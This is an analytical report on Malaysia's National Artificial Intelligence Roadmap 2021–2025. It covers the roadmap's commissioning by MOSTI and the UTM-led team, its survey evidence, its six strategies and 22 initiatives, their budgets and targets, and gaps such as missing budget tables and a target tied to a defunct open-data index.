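# Malaysia's National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025: origins, strategies and implementation

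## How the roadmap was commissioned, written and launched

The National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025 (AI-Rmap) is a five-year plan for developing and using artificial intelligence in Malaysia. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) commissioned it in late 2020, a team led from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM) wrote it over the following months, and the ministry launched it publicly in August 2022. Its six strategies contain 22 commitments, called strategic initiatives. Most have a timeline, targets and lead agencies, so readers can check whether the government did what it planned.

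### The framework that came before

Malaysia was already preparing a national AI plan. In 2018 the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), a government agency that promotes digital business, began work on a National AI Framework, expanding a big data framework from 2015. According to the New Straits Times article *MDEC to complete National AI Framework by year-end* (2019), MDEC's director of data economy, Karl Ng Kah Hou, expected in April 2019 to finish the framework by the end of that year, but the government would have to approve it before anyone implemented it. *National AI framework ready for cabinet by year-end* (Chan, 2019) gave the same date for presenting it to ministers.

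Ng was speaking at the launch of a study by Microsoft and the market research firm IDC, which scored countries' readiness for AI from one to four. In Malaysia, it surveyed 100 business leaders and 100 workers. The country scored 1.59 for investment and 1.65 for data, against 2.43 and 2.35 for Asia Pacific as a whole. Only 26% of the Malaysian organisations surveyed had started with AI. MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-RMAP)* (2021) later cited the study as evidence that the country had to catch up.

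MDEC's framework was years late. Around June 2022, a study of Malaysian AI ethics by the Asia Society, a US-based non-profit, still called it "unreleased". The study described a framework of 20 initiatives and five goals, and called the AI-Rmap an extension of it. The roadmap's text supports a looser connection. It cites "MDEC's proposed National AI Framework" in its discussion of ethical principles, where it adopts one of the five goals, improving people's quality of life. MDEC had a seat on the roadmap's technical committee, and MOSTI made it lead agency for the planned code of AI ethics.

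### The commission and the consultation

MOSTI's National Science and Research Council funded the new plan through a RM400,000 research grant to Rose Alinda Alias, a UTM professor of information systems. Alias and Puteh announced in *UTM Experts Entrusted by MOSTI to Develop the National Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the project would start on 1 December 2020 and last three months. Alias would work with four UTM colleagues (two AI specialists, a policy specialist and a communications specialist) and three industry consultants. Dzaharudin Mansor, the national technology officer of Microsoft Malaysia, represented PIKOM, the technology industry's trade body. Amir Razelan was chief executive of Seeloz, a Silicon Valley company that sells supply-chain automation, and Matthew Mavak was an independent consultant.

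The work took longer than the planned three months. The team held an online townhall on 15 March 2021, two weeks after that period ended. At about that time, AIBIG's *Town Hall Plan towards National Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the AI institute of Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, described a roadmap that was still being developed but already had its six strategies. By July 2021 the team had finished the roadmap and presented it to MOSTI. Jamil, writing for UTM's news site, reported that the activities took six months and consisted of a three-week national survey, one conference, four focus groups and ten consultation sessions with industry, all online because of Malaysia's pandemic restrictions.

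Accounts of the team's size differ. Jamil counted 20 UTM experts from five faculties and two consultants from PIKOM. The roadmap lists 12 authors, including nine from UTM, Dzaharudin from PIKOM and Amir from Seeloz. Jamil's count presumably includes people who helped but did not write.

Some of the content changed after the townhall. In the Asia Society's summary of that event, the governance strategy had four initiatives, and its plans for an ethics code included a centre for data ethics. The published strategy has five initiatives and no such centre. The published edition also seems to be abridged, because its text refers to tables with proposed budgets, but the printed tables have no budget column. The text still gives a few sums, but not enough to work out the cost of the whole plan.

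The roadmap describes its method as a "quadruple helix", meaning collaboration among government, academia, industry and society. The term covers both how the roadmap was written, with MOSTI, UTM and PIKOM as partners, and how Malaysia was to carry it out, through consortia drawn from all four groups. Society had little representation in the writing. None of the three partners represents society at large, and the societal contributors that MOSTI acknowledges are mostly groups of people who already work with AI or take an interest in it, such as Women in AI and local communities of programmers. The long list of attendees and survey respondents consists almost entirely of companies, universities and public bodies. It includes no trade union or consumer association, although the plan deals at length with retraining workers and with public fear of AI.

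### The 2021 survey

The survey was the team's main source of new evidence. It drew valid answers from 173 organisations:

| Type of organisation | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 77 | 45% |
| Government | 66 | 38% |
| Academia | 24 | 14% |
| Others | 6 | 3% |

In one block of questions, organisations reported how far they had got with nine governance measures. Most (58.2%) had done nothing to establish "the right regulations and ethical frameworks to implement AI", while 19.9% had made a start, 12.1% had got part of the way and 9.9% had finished. The same share, 58.2%, had done nothing about updating the legal system to promote AI. Almost half (47.5%) had no committee or task force for AI. Organisations had done most on securing their AI systems, though 37.6% had taken no steps to do so.

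The percentages in the governance block fit a base of about 141 answers, not 173, so 58.2% is roughly 82 organisations. The wording is also awkward, because a company can write an internal policy but cannot pass regulations or update the legal system. A manufacturer's answer of "none" is therefore weak evidence about Malaysian law, and the result is better read as a sign that few organisations had internal rules for AI.

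The team asked organisations how many people they employed in six AI-related occupations and how many they aimed to employ by 2025. The answers add up to 668 people at the time and 1,669 by 2025, an increase of about 150%. In percentage terms, the largest planned rise was for AI architects, from 40 to 171, and the smallest was for data scientists, from 201 to 432. Respondents rated a shortage of candidates as their biggest obstacle in hiring, closely followed by insufficient budgets, so the 2025 targets are a poor forecast of actual hiring.

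Respondents mostly rated their storage, bandwidth and data security as high, but 31% of the answers on using data and infrastructure for AI fell under "none" and only 16% under "full". Organisations ranked access to relevant data as the most important factor for research and development, followed by budget and then research funding.

MOSTI concedes that the survey "has its own limitations". The team compared only the public and private sectors, because the other groups were too small, and found the public sector well behind on some aspects of governance and funding. The results are more likely to overstate AI adoption in Malaysia than to understate it, because an organisation that answers a questionnaire on a national AI plan probably cares more about AI than the average employer does. The results are reasonably useful as a list of difficulties faced by interested organisations, but they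 are a weak baseline for measuring national progress, since a later survey with different respondents could show a large change even if nothing had changed in the country.

### Where the roadmap stood among national policies

Malaysia produced many technology plans in these years, and the minister's foreword presents the roadmap as aligned with four of them. Alignment is weaker than a mandate, since other ministries would have had a stronger reason to do their part if a plan approved by the prime minister had called for an AI roadmap.

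The two policies closest to MOSTI's own work were science policies. The aim of making Malaysia a "high-tech nation" by 2030 comes from MOSTI's National Policy on Science, Technology and Innovation 2021–2030, known by its Malay initials as DSTIN. The Academy of Sciences Malaysia developed the 10-10 MySTIE framework as part of the same effort, to turn science and innovation into economic growth and well-being, according to the International Science Council (2025). The roadmap has at least one specific link to DSTIN, since it proposes a new foresight committee that would also serve one of DSTIN's numbered initiatives.

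The third was the Malaysia Digital Economy Blueprint, the action plan for a national initiative called MyDIGITAL, which the government launched on 19 February 2021. The Economic Planning Unit's *Malaysia Digital Economy Blueprint* has six thrusts:

- digital transformation of the public sector
- economic competitiveness
- digital infrastructure
- digital talent
- an inclusive digital society
- a trusted, secure and ethical digital environment

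These contain 22 strategies, 48 national initiatives and 28 initiatives for particular sectors. (The AI-Rmap also uses the numbers six and 22, but its 22 are initiatives, and the two sets do not correspond.) The Blueprint runs in three phases, 2021–2022, 2023–2025 and 2026–2030. The National Digital Economy and 4IR Council, which the government set up in November 2020 and the prime minister chairs, is the top governing body. Below it are six clusters, and the MOSTI minister chairs the one for emerging technology.

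"4IR" stands for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a common label for the spread of AI, robotics, biotechnology and similar technologies. The fourth of the plans, a national 4IR policy, was launched on 1 July 2021 with the aim of making Malaysia a high-income nation, according to The Star's *Malaysia embarks on digitalisation journey with national 4IR policy launch* (2021). The Economic Planning Unit's *National Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) Policy* puts AI first among five "foundational" technologies that the country should concentrate its resources on. The others are the internet of things, blockchain, cloud computing with big data analytics, and advanced materials. The same council oversees this policy.

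The roadmap does not appear to have come from either the Blueprint or the 4IR Policy. The Blueprint mentions AI as a tool against cyber attacks and as a subject for retraining, but none of its initiatives calls for a national AI plan. The 4IR Policy's 16 strategies do not mention one either. The policy leaves the details of its initiatives to individual ministries' action plans, which allows MOSTI to write a roadmap but does not instruct it to. The timing also suggests a separate origin, since UTM's team started work on 1 December 2020, more than two months before the Blueprint's launch and seven months before the 4IR Policy's.

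The roadmap was MOSTI's project, and its writers adapted it to the larger plans as those came out. MOSTI assigned many of the tasks to bodies it did not control, including the ministries of education, higher education and human resources and the agency then in charge of modernising the public service. The council could have made these bodies carry out their tasks, but the Blueprint gave it no AI roadmap to enforce.

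### From finished text to public launch

Sources date the roadmap to either 2021 or 2022. It has a 2021 imprint, and MyDIGITAL's *Publications*, the initiative's online list of policy documents, places it under 2021. Its recorded adoption date is 1 December 2021. MOSTI launched the AI-Rmap publicly in August 2022, together with four other technology roadmaps. This is probably why lists such as AIBIG's *Policies to Drive Malaysia's AI Competitiveness* date it to 2022, though that list also dates the 4IR Policy to 2022, which is a year late.

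Some of the plan was public before the launch. The project had a website, and by May 2022 the Asia Society was citing the site's pages on healthcare, farming and education. The team had presented the completed work to MOSTI in July 2021, thirteen months before the launch. By the time of the launch, more than a year and a half of the plan's five years had passed.

Khairy Jamaluddin was MOSTI minister while the team was drafting the roadmap, but his successor, Adham Baba, wrote the foreword to the published version. The roadmap's acknowledgements name Khairy as minister, and he wrote a foreword to the 4IR Policy in the same post. The team seems to have seen the danger in this kind of turnover, because its critical success factors include a coordinating unit strong enough to outlast "any leadership and political changes within the government".

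MOSTI calls the roadmap a "living document" and planned to revise it after feedback from the website and from annual panels and workshops.

### Vision, goal and strategies

The roadmap's vision is a Malaysia where AI augments jobs, makes the country more competitive and encourages entrepreneurship, improving prosperity and well-being. It defines a high-technology nation as one where technologies like AI drive productivity across the whole economy, not only in the technology sector. It also expresses the hope that AI will raise the rate of economic growth by at least 30%. The goal for the five years is narrower, a "self-sustaining AI Innovation Ecosystem" that works through the quadruple helix and follows a set of principles for responsible AI. Making the ecosystem self-sustaining is the demanding part, since it implies that the network of companies, researchers and agencies would eventually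 carry on without special government support.

The roadmap has six strategies, which are broad areas of work, each with a sub-goal for 2025. Under them are 22 commitments called strategic initiatives, numbered from 1.1 to 6.4. The activities of each initiative are divided into three successive periods called horizons, whose dates vary. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), an entry supplied by Malaysia's own contact point, gives a single set of dates (2021–2022, 2023–2024 and 2025), but these fit only part of the plan. For infrastructure and the innovation ecosystem, the first horizon is 2021 alone, and for initiative 5.2 the first two horizons overlap in 2022. Whether an activity was late therefore depends on the dates for its own strategy.

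| Strategy | Initiatives | Sub-goal for 2025 | Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establishing AI governance | 1.1–1.5 | An AI Coordination and Implementation Unit (AI-CIU), answering to the MOSTI minister | 2021–2022, 2023–2024, 2025 onwards |
| 2. Advancing AI research and development | 2.1–2.5 | A robust research and development ecosystem | 2021–2022, 2023–2024, 2025 onwards |
| 3. Escalating digital infrastructure to enable AI | 3.1–3.3 | Digital infrastructure for AI | 2021, 2022–2023, 2024–2025 |
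| 4. Fostering AI talents | 4.1–4.3 | AI specialists and a workforce skilled in AI | 2021–2022, 2023–2024, 2025 onwards |
| 5. Acculturating AI | 5.1–5.2 | More public awareness and wider adoption | 5.1: 2021–2022, 2023–2024, 2025 onwards; 5.2: 2021–2022, 2022–2023, 2024–2025 |
| 6. Kick-starting a national AI innovation ecosystem | 6.1–6.4 | An innovation hub (AI-Catalyst), a virtual host for project consortia | 2021, 2022–2023, 2024–2025 |

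## What it planned for governance, research and innovation

The rest of the plan relied on Strategies 1, 2 and 6, which cover a unit to run it, money for research, and consortia to build AI systems for national problems. Each initiative has a table of activities, targets and agencies. The tables assign activities, but not targets, to time periods called horizons, so most targets have no deadline except the end of the plan. In Strategies 1 and 2, even that deadline is open-ended, because the last horizon is "2025 onwards". The tables list all agencies in one column, "Lead Agency & Collaborators", and don't show which one leads when there are several.

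### The coordinating unit

MOSTI justified Strategy 1 by arguing that Malaysia had no central structure for coordinating AI. It said that agencies planned and ran most of their AI work "in silo", and that many wasted money and staff time as a result. The ministry gave no example of duplicated work and no estimate of the waste. The complaint was common, though. In 2024, the Tech for Good Institute's *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* still described overlapping efforts, and reported broad support for a central AI agency among participants in the institute's discussions.

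MOSTI's remedy was the AI-CIU, the "apex government body on all matters related to AI", which would arbitrate every AI issue in the country. The unit was to be lean and independent, yet answer directly to the MOSTI minister. It would first set up a foresight committee to look out for new technologies and advocate policies. The committee's members would come from the foresight institute MIGHT, MOSTI's foresight division, other ministries, universities, industry and the public, and could change with the agenda. On the committee's advice, the AI-CIU would then form temporary committees on subjects such as research, digital ethics and law.

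The unit has wide powers, but MOSTI mentions no law, staff or budget for it. A body under one minister would also struggle to settle a dispute between two others. Initiative 1.1 is titled "Establishing AI Coordination and Implementation Unit", but its table has no row for establishing the unit, so the most important body in the plan has no start date.

That gap affects much of the rest of the plan, since the AI-CIU was also to apply the ethics code and decide how to form the consortia. The OECD entry lists the unit first among the ways of monitoring the roadmap. The unit would count as delivered if it was operating and other ministries accepted its decisions, but a committee that only heard progress reports would fall well short.

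### Laws, ethics and data

The other commitments in Strategy 1 are documents, workshops and rules for the whole government. Much of the work fell to the Malaysian Administrative Modernisation and Management Planning Unit (MAMPU), the agency then modernising the public service.

| Initiative | Planned work | Targets | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 AI-CIU | Review laws, policies and incentives; develop standards, an investment fund policy and a risk management system; turn Technology Park Malaysia into a National AI Park | Unspecified numbers of reviews, standards, promotion programmes and incentives; one fund policy; one risk management system; one AI park | MOSTI, trade and finance ministries, communications regulator |
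| 1.2 Digital platform | Build a platform for government, academia, industry and society to exchange views; collect all AI-related policies on it; extend it to other ministries | One platform; unspecified numbers of local talents and companies | MOSTI, MAMPU |
| 1.3 Cybersecurity | Apply cybersecurity policy to all government AI projects, then monitor the results and the losses from attacks | 4 workshops; 2 monitoring studies; adoption by 100% of ministries and agencies | MAMPU, Chief Government Security Officer, National Cyber Security Agency, all ministries |
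| 1.4 AI principles | Study other codes of AI ethics; distribute a Malaysian code and have the AI-CIU apply it | 2 international conferences; a benchmark study; a code and guideline | MDEC |
| 1.5 Data sharing | Write guidelines for sharing and classifying government data; draft model agreements for the consortia | 8 workshops; data sharing by 100% of ministries and agencies; twice as much useful public data; a top-40 place in the Global Open Data Index; agreement templates | MAMPU, communications ministry, MDEC; also MOSTI for the templates |

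Several targets in initiative 1.1 are placeholders. The target for legal work is the "number" of policies, regulations and guidelines reviewed, without a figure, so a single review would meet it even if it led to no recommendations or changes in law. The risk management system is to be developed, promoted and then built into public-private partnerships, but MOSTI does not explain which risks it would cover or who would have to use it.

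The cybersecurity target is much more definite because it covers a set share of a known group. The two monitoring studies could show whether every ministry had complied, but people outside government could tell only if the studies were published.

For the code of ethics, MOSTI starts from seven principles of responsible AI:

- **Fairness:** a system should make the same recommendation to people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications.
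- **Reliability, safety and control:** it should work consistently even in unexpected conditions, especially in fields such as transport and healthcare.
- **Privacy and security:** it should comply with privacy laws and protect personal data from theft and misuse.
- **Inclusiveness:** it should serve a broad range of people, including disabled people and minorities.
- **Transparency:** organisations should be open about what they do with people's data and about the risks.
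- **Accountability:** the people who design and deploy a system should answer for how it operates, perhaps with oversight from internal review boards like those in healthcare.
- **Pursuit of human benefits and happiness:** AI is a tool, and its purpose should be to promote human well-being.

The seven principles are clearer than the version of AI governance the team presented at its townhall in March 2021, which the Asia Society found confusing. That version had four "axes" (human-centricity, explainability, transparency and ethics), with no explanation of what they would mean in Malaysia. The principles are explained, but they are still aims. A hospital could not use the paragraph on fairness to test a diagnostic system, for example, so the code had to supply the working rules.

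Under the townhall plan, the code would be drafted in 2021–2022 and the final version would go out to stakeholders in 2023–2024. Publishing the code would complete only part of initiative 1.4, which also required the AI-CIU to apply it across the innovation ecosystem.

The privacy principle requires compliance with "applicable privacy laws", but the Asia Society pointed out that Malaysia's main data protection law, the Personal Data Protection Act, did not cover the government. The Act therefore did not apply to a ministry's AI system.

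Agencies shared little data with each other at the outset. The Asia Society reported that many had no integrated database and some charged even other agencies for data. The Chief Government Security Office had already released guidance on classifying data in 2021, so a classification guideline alone would be weak evidence that the roadmap had changed anything. Better evidence would be agencies exchanging data they had previously withheld or sold. The target of doubling the "useful data" open to the public has no baseline and no definition of "useful".

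### An index that had already stopped

The only external measure in Strategy 1 was a place in the top 40 of the Global Open Data Index. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, ran the index. Volunteers and expert reviewers checked whether governments published key datasets, such as election results, public spending and maps, in a form that anyone could reuse. The index grew from 60 countries in 2013 to 94 in the 2016/17 edition, according to the foundation's *Tracking the state of open government data*.

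That edition appears to have been the last. Its data run only to March 2017, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which carries a notice that the project is "no longer active". The foundation had also told its members that it would not run a global index in 2018. MOSTI's target was therefore impossible to meet when UTM's team wrote it in 2021. It would have been hard to meet anyway, since Malaysia had fallen from 98th in 2014 to 112th in 2015, according to Open Knowledge's *Malaysia 10% open* (2015).

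Malaysia came first in the 2024/25 Open Data Inventory, up from 67th, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tops open data rankings in historic first* (2025). Open Data Watch runs this ranking, which assesses official statistics. The result reflects well on Malaysia's statistics office, but it does not meet the roadmap's target, which refers to a similarly named ranking from a different organisation.

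### Research

The background to Strategy 2 is a national goal of raising spending on all research from 1.08% of GDP to 3.5% by 2030. MOSTI's commitments on AI are small by comparison.

| Initiative | Planned work | Targets | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Fundamental and applied research | Foresight studies in 2021–2022 to set priorities; then research on new AI technologies; then finished systems | An updated list of priority areas; "next-generation AI systems" | MOSTI, higher education and trade ministries |
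| 2.2 AI in all fields of research | Scholarships and fellowships in five priority areas, then in others from 2023; grants for projects outside science and technology | 20 postgraduate scholarships; 20 postdoctoral fellowships; 50 fundamental and 50 applied projects | MOSTI, higher education and trade ministries |
| 2.3 National research institutes | Promote AI centres of excellence from 2021–2022 and fund their research | 10 centres; 20 projects | MOSTI and the institutes' own ministries |
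| 2.4 Global platforms | Set up policy sandboxes in 2021–2022 for cloud computing and data sharing | One cloud-based sandbox | MOSTI, higher education and trade ministries |
| 2.5 Research funding | Ring-fence RM10 million in 2021–2022 for the priority areas and RM15 million in 2023–2024 for others; then raise funds through cross-border agreements | More publications on fundamental advanced AI; a "20% allocation for AI R&D investments" | MOSTI, trade ministry |

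The roadmap's overview page has the wrong titles for the last two initiatives. For 2.5, it repeats the title of the data-sharing initiative from Strategy 1, so anyone who read only the overview would not know that the plan had an initiative on research funding.

Scholarships and fellowships are the easiest of these to check, since a list of 40 award holders would be enough. The centres need more care because initiative 2.3 is about national research institutes, so only new centres inside those institutes should count towards the ten. That excludes the three AI centres of excellence that Malaysia's public universities already had when the team was writing, since the universities are separate bodies.

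A policy sandbox is a controlled setting where people can try something under special rules. MOSTI wanted researchers to be able to use hyperscale cloud services, the very large computing services that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell, and to share local and foreign data while protecting privacy. A sandbox would need written rules that let researchers do something they could not do before, so buying cloud credits for a few laboratories would not be enough.

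Ring-fencing money means reserving it, usually within an existing budget, so the RM25 million may have been relabelled research funds rather than new money. It was also a small sum for the 120 projects to be funded under Initiatives 2.2 and 2.3. If it had to pay for all of them, each would get about RM208,000, roughly half of what the council paid UTM to write the roadmap. MOSTI does not explain whether the projects had other funding.

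The "20% allocation" cannot be verified because MOSTI does not state the total. It could be a fifth of MOSTI's research grants, of all public research spending or of something else. MOSTI also divides Strategy 2 into 44.1% for fundamental research, 43% for applied research and 12.9% for supporting work, again without stating the total.

### How a consortium would work

Strategy 6 was meant to turn research into working products, mainly through AI-Catalyst, which MOSTI calls an "AI factory". AI-Catalyst would have no premises. It would consist of an administrative office and industry-led consortia, each building an AI system for one national problem.

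An organisation with a problem to solve, such as a ministry or a plantation company, would provide data and some of the money. AI companies would build the product, and universities would contribute researchers and students. AI-Catalyst's office would handle the agreements between them, and the AI-CIU would supply guidelines, incentives and monitoring. MOSTI reasoned that partners inside a consortium could share data under common rules with "less hindrance", and that pooling specialists would ease the shortage. Society, the fourth part of the quadruple helix, has no evident role in this arrangement, and none of the six main actors in MOSTI's ecosystem represents citizens or civil society.

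Project 6, a system for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, has the clearest targets of the use cases. It was to cut spending on supplies by 20% and logistics costs by 40%. The design adds a layer of AI to the existing workflow. Government officials set goals in a "control tower". A model combines these goals with the supply chain's limits, orders doses from suppliers and replenishes stocks at the distribution centre, the warehouse and the vaccination site. Citizens register and join a queue, and the software apparently approves appointments once it has matched them to supplies.

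MOSTI does not name the consortium's members. Under the general consortium arrangement, the health authorities would provide the registration and stock data, a software company would build the model, and university researchers would help develop and test it. Success would mean vaccination sites using the system, with cost figures from before and after, but MOSTI gives no baseline for either percentage. The first results from any use case were due in 2022–2023, which was late for an emergency already under way in 2021.

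Here are all 11 use cases:

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agriculture and forestry | Automate purchasing and stock control in the palm-oil supply chain |
| 2 | Agriculture and forestry | Harvest oil palms with autonomous vehicles, drones and exoskeletons |
| 3 | Education | Personalise students' lessons |
| 4 | Education | Mark exams and give feedback automatically |
| 5 | Education | Match graduates' skills to employers' requirements |
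| 6 | Healthcare | Distribute COVID-19 vaccines and schedule doses |
| 7 | Healthcare | Support proactive care for cardiovascular disease |
| 8 | Healthcare | Analyse eye images to prevent blindness |
| 9 | Healthcare | Predict how a cleft will change when a patient wears a 3D-printed mould before surgery |
| 10 | Smart cities and transport | Automate maintenance, repair and operations for public transport |
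| 11 | Public services | Automate routine government work |

The roadmap is vague about what the projects must produce. Its target is "implementation and delivery" of all 11 projects, which could mean anything from a prototype to a national service. It also mistakenly gives Project 5 nearly the same objective as Project 3, so Project 5's purpose is clear only from the accompanying diagram.

The timetable was also a difficulty. AI-Catalyst's office and all 11 consortia were due "within the first year". The table dates that year to 2021 rather than from the public launch, so the deadline had passed before the roadmap was launched.

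### Why supply chains

MOSTI wanted Malaysia to become a world leader in AI for supply chains. It reasoned that the economy relies on manufacturing, plantations, trade, logistics and retail, all of which depend on moving goods efficiently, and that the country has two of Southeast Asia's top five ports. Supply chains had also become too complex for people to manage unaided. Other countries were focusing on defence, cybersecurity, energy and healthcare, which left room for Malaysia to specialise in something else.

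MOSTI makes a reasonable case that supply chains matter to Malaysia, but a weaker one that Malaysia could lead the world in them, because the ministry does not compare the country's companies or researchers in this field with those elsewhere. The document also praises the supply-chain software of Seeloz, co-author Amir Razelan's company, as a world first. Nothing in the document shows that his business influenced the choice of supply chains, but an independent assessment would have made that choice more convincing.

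The projects also follow the specialism only loosely. MOSTI counts four of the 11 as directly addressing supply chains. It does not name the four, but they clearly include the palm-oil and vaccine systems.

The Asia Society raised a different concern, that automation on palm-oil plantations could give companies more control over low-paid workers. Malaysian plantations have faced allegations of forced labour. Automation could also relieve the labour shortage behind some of the industry's problems. MOSTI's objectives for the two palm-oil projects cover profitability, efficiency, productivity and revenue, but include no measure of working conditions.

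### The budget for Strategy 6

Of the three strategies, only Strategy 6 has a stated total, RM60.4 million. MOSTI gives separate sums for two of the strategy's four initiatives, which leaves RM6.9 million for the other two.

| Initiative | Planned work | Targets | Agencies | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 AI-Catalyst | Office and consortia in 2021; a network for technology providers to share resources in 2022–2023; a self-sustaining hub in 2024–2025 | One office; 11 consortia | MOSTI | RM6.9 million together with 6.3 |
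| 6.2 Use cases | Start in 2021; first results in 2022–2023; the rest in 2024–2025 | 11 use cases; half the funding from MOSTI's Malaysia Grand Challenge fund and half from government-industry matching grants | MOSTI, higher education ministry, other ministries concerned | RM50 million |
| 6.3 Collaboration platform | A national alliance of AI groups in 2021; investment guidelines for start-ups and a directory of experts in 2022–2023; a regional supply-chain centre in 2024–2025 | One of each | MOSTI, higher education and trade ministries | RM6.9 million together with 6.1 |
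| 6.4 International links | Exchanges between governments in 2021; cross-border agreements from 2022 | One official platform; 5 international discussions; 5 signed agreements | MOSTI | RM3.5 million |

The RM50 million covers ten use cases, because MAMPU was to pay for Project 11 itself. That is an average of RM5 million each, which looks low for some of them. Project 2 involves a harvesting vehicle, a drone system, an exoskeleton and a monitoring centre, so RM5 million would allow an average of RM1.25 million for each. The RM6.9 million, about RM1.4 million a year over five years, had to support AI-Catalyst's office, a regional research centre, the alliance and the directory.

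A longer original probably contained a finer budget breakdown. The published text is missing budget columns, cites table numbers up to at least 55 that the printed tables don't have, and refers to a missing note on the cloud sandbox. It also places the use cases in "Section 7", though they are in the fifth chapter. MOSTI does not appear to have made a fuller version public. Without it, nobody outside the government can divide the RM6.9 million between the hub and the collaboration platform, or work out what Strategies 1 and 2 were supposed to cost.

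## What it planned for infrastructure, talent and public adoption

MOSTI had less control over Strategies 3, 4 and 5, which cover digital infrastructure, skilled workers and the wider use of AI. Other ministries, the agencies for small business and telecommunications, and in some places private companies were responsible for most of the work. The roadmap does not list MOSTI as an agency for any part of Strategy 4, which has the plan's largest training targets.

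Most of the targets count what an agency produces or how many people it reaches, such as podcasts, registered users and workshop attendees. An agency can meet such a target by spending enough money, even if nothing changes afterwards. A few targets measure results, such as the share of small firms using cloud computing. These are better evidence of whether the plan worked, but they need a baseline, and some could improve for reasons unrelated to the roadmap. MOSTI also proposed a yearly assessment of AI's effect on the economy. The OECD entry lists this assessment among the ways of monitoring the plan, but no strategy's table assigns it to an agency.

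### Cloud computing, storage and broadband

Strategy 3 starts from the fact that organisations no longer have to buy expensive computing equipment. They can rent computing power and storage from cloud companies, which lowers the cost of starting with AI.

| Initiative | Planned work | Targets | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Cloud | Establish a baseline for cloud use in 2021; measure adoption and offer incentives from 2022–2023 | 2 studies; 80% of organisations or small firms (875,000 firms) using cloud computing and storage for AI | SME Corp (the small-business agency), investment agency MIDA, cloud companies |
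| 3.2 Data sharing | Provide storage for the AI-Catalyst consortia from 2021 | 50 terabytes per project per year | MOSTI |
| 3.3 Connectivity | Carry out the JENDELA broadband plan from 2021; extend lower connection costs to universities and companies working on AI from 2022–2023 | Internet access for 100% of households and organisations; costs "like Singapore"; "100% real-time broadband access" | Communications regulator, telecoms companies |

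The number 875,000 also appears in the Economic Planning Unit's Blueprint, but as the number of micro, small and medium enterprises that should adopt eCommerce by 2025. The Blueprint also has an 80% cloud target, for the government's own storage by 2022. The roadmap's target looks like a combination of the two, although MOSTI gives no source for it.

Using the cloud for AI is much harder for a small firm than selling online, because it requires usable data and someone who knows what to do with it. According to the Blueprint, 44% of these firms already used cloud computing, but more than 80% of those users mainly stored documents, photos and videos. Fewer than 9% of the firms therefore used it mainly for anything else. A count of every firm with cloud storage could suggest great progress even if few of them used AI.

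The wording is also ambiguous. The 875,000 firms could be the 80% target, which implies a total of about 1.09 million, or they could be the total, which implies a target of 700,000. Either target is hard to reconcile with Strategy 5, under which agencies would introduce only 5,000 small firms to AI.

Incentives were a reasonable choice, because organisations in the 2021 survey rated their access to cost-effective AI as low. But there were obstacles besides cost. The Asia Society reported that when MDEC met 29 government agencies in 2019, their main concern about the cloud was security, and they were also unsure how to classify their data. The providers that MOSTI lists as collaborators, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had a commercial interest in the target, and a Microsoft Malaysia executive co-wrote the roadmap, so there is good reason for someone other than the providers to measure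 adoption.

The storage target totals 550 terabytes a year across all 11 projects. It measures only the capacity provided, so MOSTI could meet it without storing any data. The number of datasets that consortium members shared would have been a better measure for the "Enabling data sharing" initiative.

Universal internet access is a real result, but little of it could be credited to the roadmap. JENDELA was a 2020 revision of an existing broadband plan, and the Blueprint has the same target for households. The Blueprint's baseline is that 90.1% of households had an internet connection in 2019. Many of these relied on mobile service, since only 35.3% of urban and 11.7% of rural households had fixed broadband.

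The AI-Rmap added a plan for cheaper connections for universities and AI companies. MOSTI refers to a note on the Singapore comparison, but the published edition omits it, so the target does not specify a price. "Real-time broadband access" is not a standard measure, and the phrase may be a garbled reference to the Blueprint's planned platform for real-time data on broadband demand.

### Who counts as AI talent

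MOSTI defines AI talents as people with the technical skills to "strategize, develop, deploy, maintain and manage AI solutions" in line with its principles of responsible AI. It names four types: data scientists, developers, engineers and researchers. Strategy 4 would increase their number by educating new people, retraining existing workers, attracting experts from abroad, and bringing others back from retirement or career breaks.

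| Initiative | Planned work | Start | Targets | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Education | AI for Kids and Teens; AI principles in secondary schools | 2021–2022 | 200,000 "Future AI Talents" | Education ministry |
| 4.1 | AI across undergraduate subjects; industry-based AI courses | 2021–2022 | 1,000 graduates with industry exposure (2,000 in the pipeline) | Higher education ministry, technologists' board MBOT |
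| 4.1 | Matching grants for professionals' postgraduate study | 2021–2022 | 20 doctorates (40 in the pipeline); 100 master's degrees (400 in the pipeline) | Higher education ministry, MBOT, MDEC |
| 4.1 | Online certificates; a training platform for educators; certification for trainers | 2023–2024 | 1,000 certified professionals; 87,500 educators; 2,000 trainers | Education, higher education, finance and trade ministries, MBOT |
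| 4.2 Reskilling | AI-RUS, an online training platform | 2021–2022 | 500,000 registered employees; 5,000 active monthly users; 30,000 registered small firms; reskilling for 50,000 workers, 133,000 technicians and skilled labourers, and 5,000 employers or top managers | Malaysia Productivity Corporation, human resources ministry, MDEC |
| 4.2 | Subsidies for AI and data science courses | 2023–2024 | 5,000 programmes | Human resources ministry and its training fund, HRDF |
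| 4.3 Attraction and return | Back-to-work programme with childcare and remote work | 2021–2022 | 10,000 people back at work | Women's and human resources ministries, Public Service Department |
| 4.3 | Camps, data competitions and awards for women | 2021–2022 | 1,000 women | Human resources ministry |
| 4.3 | Talent visa for leading experts | 2021–2022 | 100 "AI Champions" | Human resources ministry |

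Few of the people in these targets would meet MOSTI's own definition. The 200,000 "Future AI Talents" are schoolchildren, and their programme was meant to teach them how AI works so that they would not overestimate it. The aim is worthwhile, but attendance figures would not show whether the children understood AI any better, and counting them as AI specialists would be misleading.

The degree targets are easier to check, because universities keep records of who graduates. Counting students who were still enrolled separately was sensible, since someone who began a part-time doctorate in 2022 might well not finish by 2025. But the targets are small. Organisations in the 2021 survey planned to add 1,001 AI staff by 2025, so 1,000 new graduates would barely have been enough for those organisations alone.

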